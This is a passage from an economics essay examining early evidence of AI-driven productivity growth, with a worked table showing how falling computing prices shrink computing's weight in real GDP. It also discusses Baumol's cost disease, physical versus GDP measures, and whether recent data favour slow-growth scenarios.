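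The most striking exception is the information sector, which covers publishing, broadcasting, telecoms and data processing. Output per worker there rose 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, up from an average of 7.7 percent a year since 2010, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The sector employs only 1.8 percent of workers, but each produces about four times the national average, so it accounts for roughly 7 percent of output. Six extra percentage points of growth there would add about 0.4 points to growth in the whole economy.

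That would be a substantial effect for such a small sector. However, the sector includes data centres, whose output can rise sharply when companies install more computers, even if nobody works any differently. Part of the gain may therefore come from building AI rather than using it.

Statistical studies also give mixed results. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) finds that AI raised productivity in its main model, but the result is less robust under other assumptions about when AI became widespread. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reports that in March 2026 Goldman Sachs found no meaningful link between AI and productivity across the economy, but gains of about 30 percent in two specific uses. Executives surveyed for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze,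 Edwards and colleagues, 2026) said AI had made their firms more productive, but the measured gains were smaller than the perceived ones.

AI can produce large gains in single tasks but only small gains in national output, because most firms still use it lightly. Even where it is used, a programmer who writes code 30 percent faster may still have to wait for the same colleague to approve it.

### Why a cheaper product can lose weight in GDP

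Suppose an economy sells only haircuts and computing. Every year people buy 90 haircuts at $10 each. Computing gets ten times cheaper each year, and people respond by buying five times as much.

| Year | Units of computing | Price per unit | Spending on computing | Share of GDP | Growth in real GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $1 | $100 | 10 percent | |
| 2 | 500 | $0.10 | $50 | 5.3 percent | 21 percent |
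| 3 | 2,500 | $0.01 | $25 | 2.7 percent | 11 percent |
| 4 | 12,500 | $0.001 | $12.50 | 1.4 percent | 6 percent |

Computing grows at the same rate every year, but it adds less and less to real GDP because people spend a shrinking share of their money on it. The growth rates follow the US method, which takes the geometric average of growth at the previous year's prices and growth at the current year's prices. In the second year, the 400 extra units of computing are worth $400 at the previous year's prices, so GDP grows 40 percent. At the current year's prices they are worth only $40, so GDP grows 4.4 percent. The average is 21 percent.

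Computers have spread almost everywhere, but their share of the US economy has stayed small because, as Jones points out, their prices fell fast enough to outweigh that spread.

AI may be an extreme case. The economists Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey estimate that the US AI sector produced about $250 billion of output in 2025, less than 1 percent of GDP, and that its quality-adjusted output grew by more than 2,000 percent a year (Marginal Revolution, *AI in gdp*, 2026). The growth came from more data centres, better chips and, above all, better algorithms. More efficient chips let each dollar buy more computing, so spending alone understates how much AI people are getting (Conversable Economist, 2026).

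But using that growth rate in GDP would give an absurd result. With the averaging method in the table, a product with 0.8 percent of spending and 21-fold growth would add about eight percentage points to real growth in one year. Most AI services are also inputs, not final products, and 20 times as much computing is rarely worth 20 times as much to the user. Korinek and McKelvey recommend separate accounts for AI, which would record the quantities without adding them to GDP.

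Some products get more expensive as others get cheaper. The economist William Baumol explained why in the 1960s, using the example of musicians. A Beethoven string quartet takes four players about as long to perform now as it did in his day, so their productivity hardly rises. But orchestras compete for workers with industries whose productivity does rise, so musicians' pay goes up anyway and concerts become more expensive. The same applies to barbers, teachers and nurses. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

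Suppose better computing doubles wages in the haircut economy. A barber who still gives the same number of haircuts a day now has to charge $20. If people keep buying 90 haircuts, spending on them also doubles, and haircuts' share of GDP rises even faster than in the table. Growth of the whole economy then depends more and more on haircutting, where productivity isn't rising.

None of this is a measurement error, because if people already have plenty of computing, another fivefold increase is worth less to them than the last one. The cost disease is how the low elasticity of substitution that limits growth in Jones and Tonetti's model shows up in prices. It ends if machines learn to do the work where productivity grows slowly, such as cutting hair, since the cost of a machine doesn't rise with wages elsewhere.

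### GDP, physical output and free benefits

GDP counts only what people buy and sell, plus a few estimated items such as the rent that homeowners would pay themselves. If someone pays a lawyer $500 for a will, GDP includes the $500. If a free chatbot writes an equally good will instead, GDP is $500 lower unless the person spends the money on something else. If they do, GDP is the same as with the lawyer, even though they have both the will and whatever the $500 bought. AI could therefore make people much better off while barely changing GDP.

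Physical statistics count tonnes of steel, kilowatt-hours or machine tools, whatever their price. They can diverge from GDP in either direction. If factories made ten times as many robots and sold each for a twentieth of today's price, spending on robots would halve. Nvidia's income from designing chips adds to American GDP but requires hardly any American steel. Physical measures can also mislead, since a data centre uses electricity whether or not its work is useful, and a country can use less steel because it has switched to aluminium.

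An industrial acceleration would show up first in physical statistics, especially machinery and metals output and factory construction. It would show up later in energy output, which in Binder's model doubles years after machinery and metals output does, and it would not show up in the value of free services. GDP would count the new machinery as investment, but it is published quarterly, is heavily revised, and depends on price estimates that would be least reliable when prices were changing fastest.

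By these measures, American industry is not accelerating. Furman reports that spending on factory construction fell 22 percent over the past year after adjusting for costs, and spending on warehouses fell 13 percent. Construction for the power industry, which here includes oil and gas, rose 6 percent, probably in part to serve data centres. Manufacturing output rose only 0.8 percent in the year to the third quarter, although output of durable goods, which include machinery and electronics, rose 3.3 percent.

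US figures alone could miss an acceleration elsewhere, because much of the equipment comes from Asia. World output of AI chips is growing explosively, but the boom is still narrow enough to cause shortages. According to 金融界, US consumer prices for a category that includes computers and other electronics rose almost 8 percent in the year to March 2026, after falling about 3 percent a year for three years. If the economy could quickly build more of everything, these prices would have started falling again once production caught up.

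### Do weak gains so far favour the slow-growth view?

The answer depends on how large an effect the faster forecasts imply for 2026. We can test this roughly using Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios for 2030. We again assume that in August 2024 people used AI for 2 percent of all work and were 25 percent more productive when they did, and we use the same logistic path to 2030. The table shows how much AI would have added to yearly productivity growth in the two years after August 2024 if that gain stayed at 25 percent, and if it rose steadily towards each scenario's 2030 value.

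| Scenario | Share of work done with AI, August 2026 | Added growth per year, constant gain | Added growth per year, rising gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 3 percent | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Substantial | 4 percent | 0.2 points | 0.5 points |
| Extreme | 6 percent | 0.5 points | 1.6 points |

Most of these effects are too small to detect. Productivity growth over the past year was 0.2 percentage points above its long-run average and 0.9 points above its 2007–2019 average, so the data are consistent with AI having contributed nothing or half a point. In the speech *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*, New York Fed president Williams (2026) calls understanding structural change as it happens one of the most fundamental challenges policymakers face.

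Only the bottom right-hand figure fits the evidence poorly. If AI had added 1.6 points to last year's growth, everything else would have contributed 0.8 points, about half the slow rate of 2007–2019. The productivity J-curve might be hiding some of the gain. Still, the data make it unlikely that the extreme scenario is well under way, though growth could catch up later if AI agents quickly took over whole jobs.

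The weak gains slightly favour the slow-growth view, because a few versions of the fast view predicted larger gains by now. They are almost no evidence against Binder's calculation, which begins only after full automation. Flat manufacturing output in 2026 shows that the industrial explosion hasn't started, which is consistent with that calculation.

The next few years should be more informative. By the start of 2030, annual GDP growth would be more than six times as high in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, a gap too large for any plausible revision to obscure.
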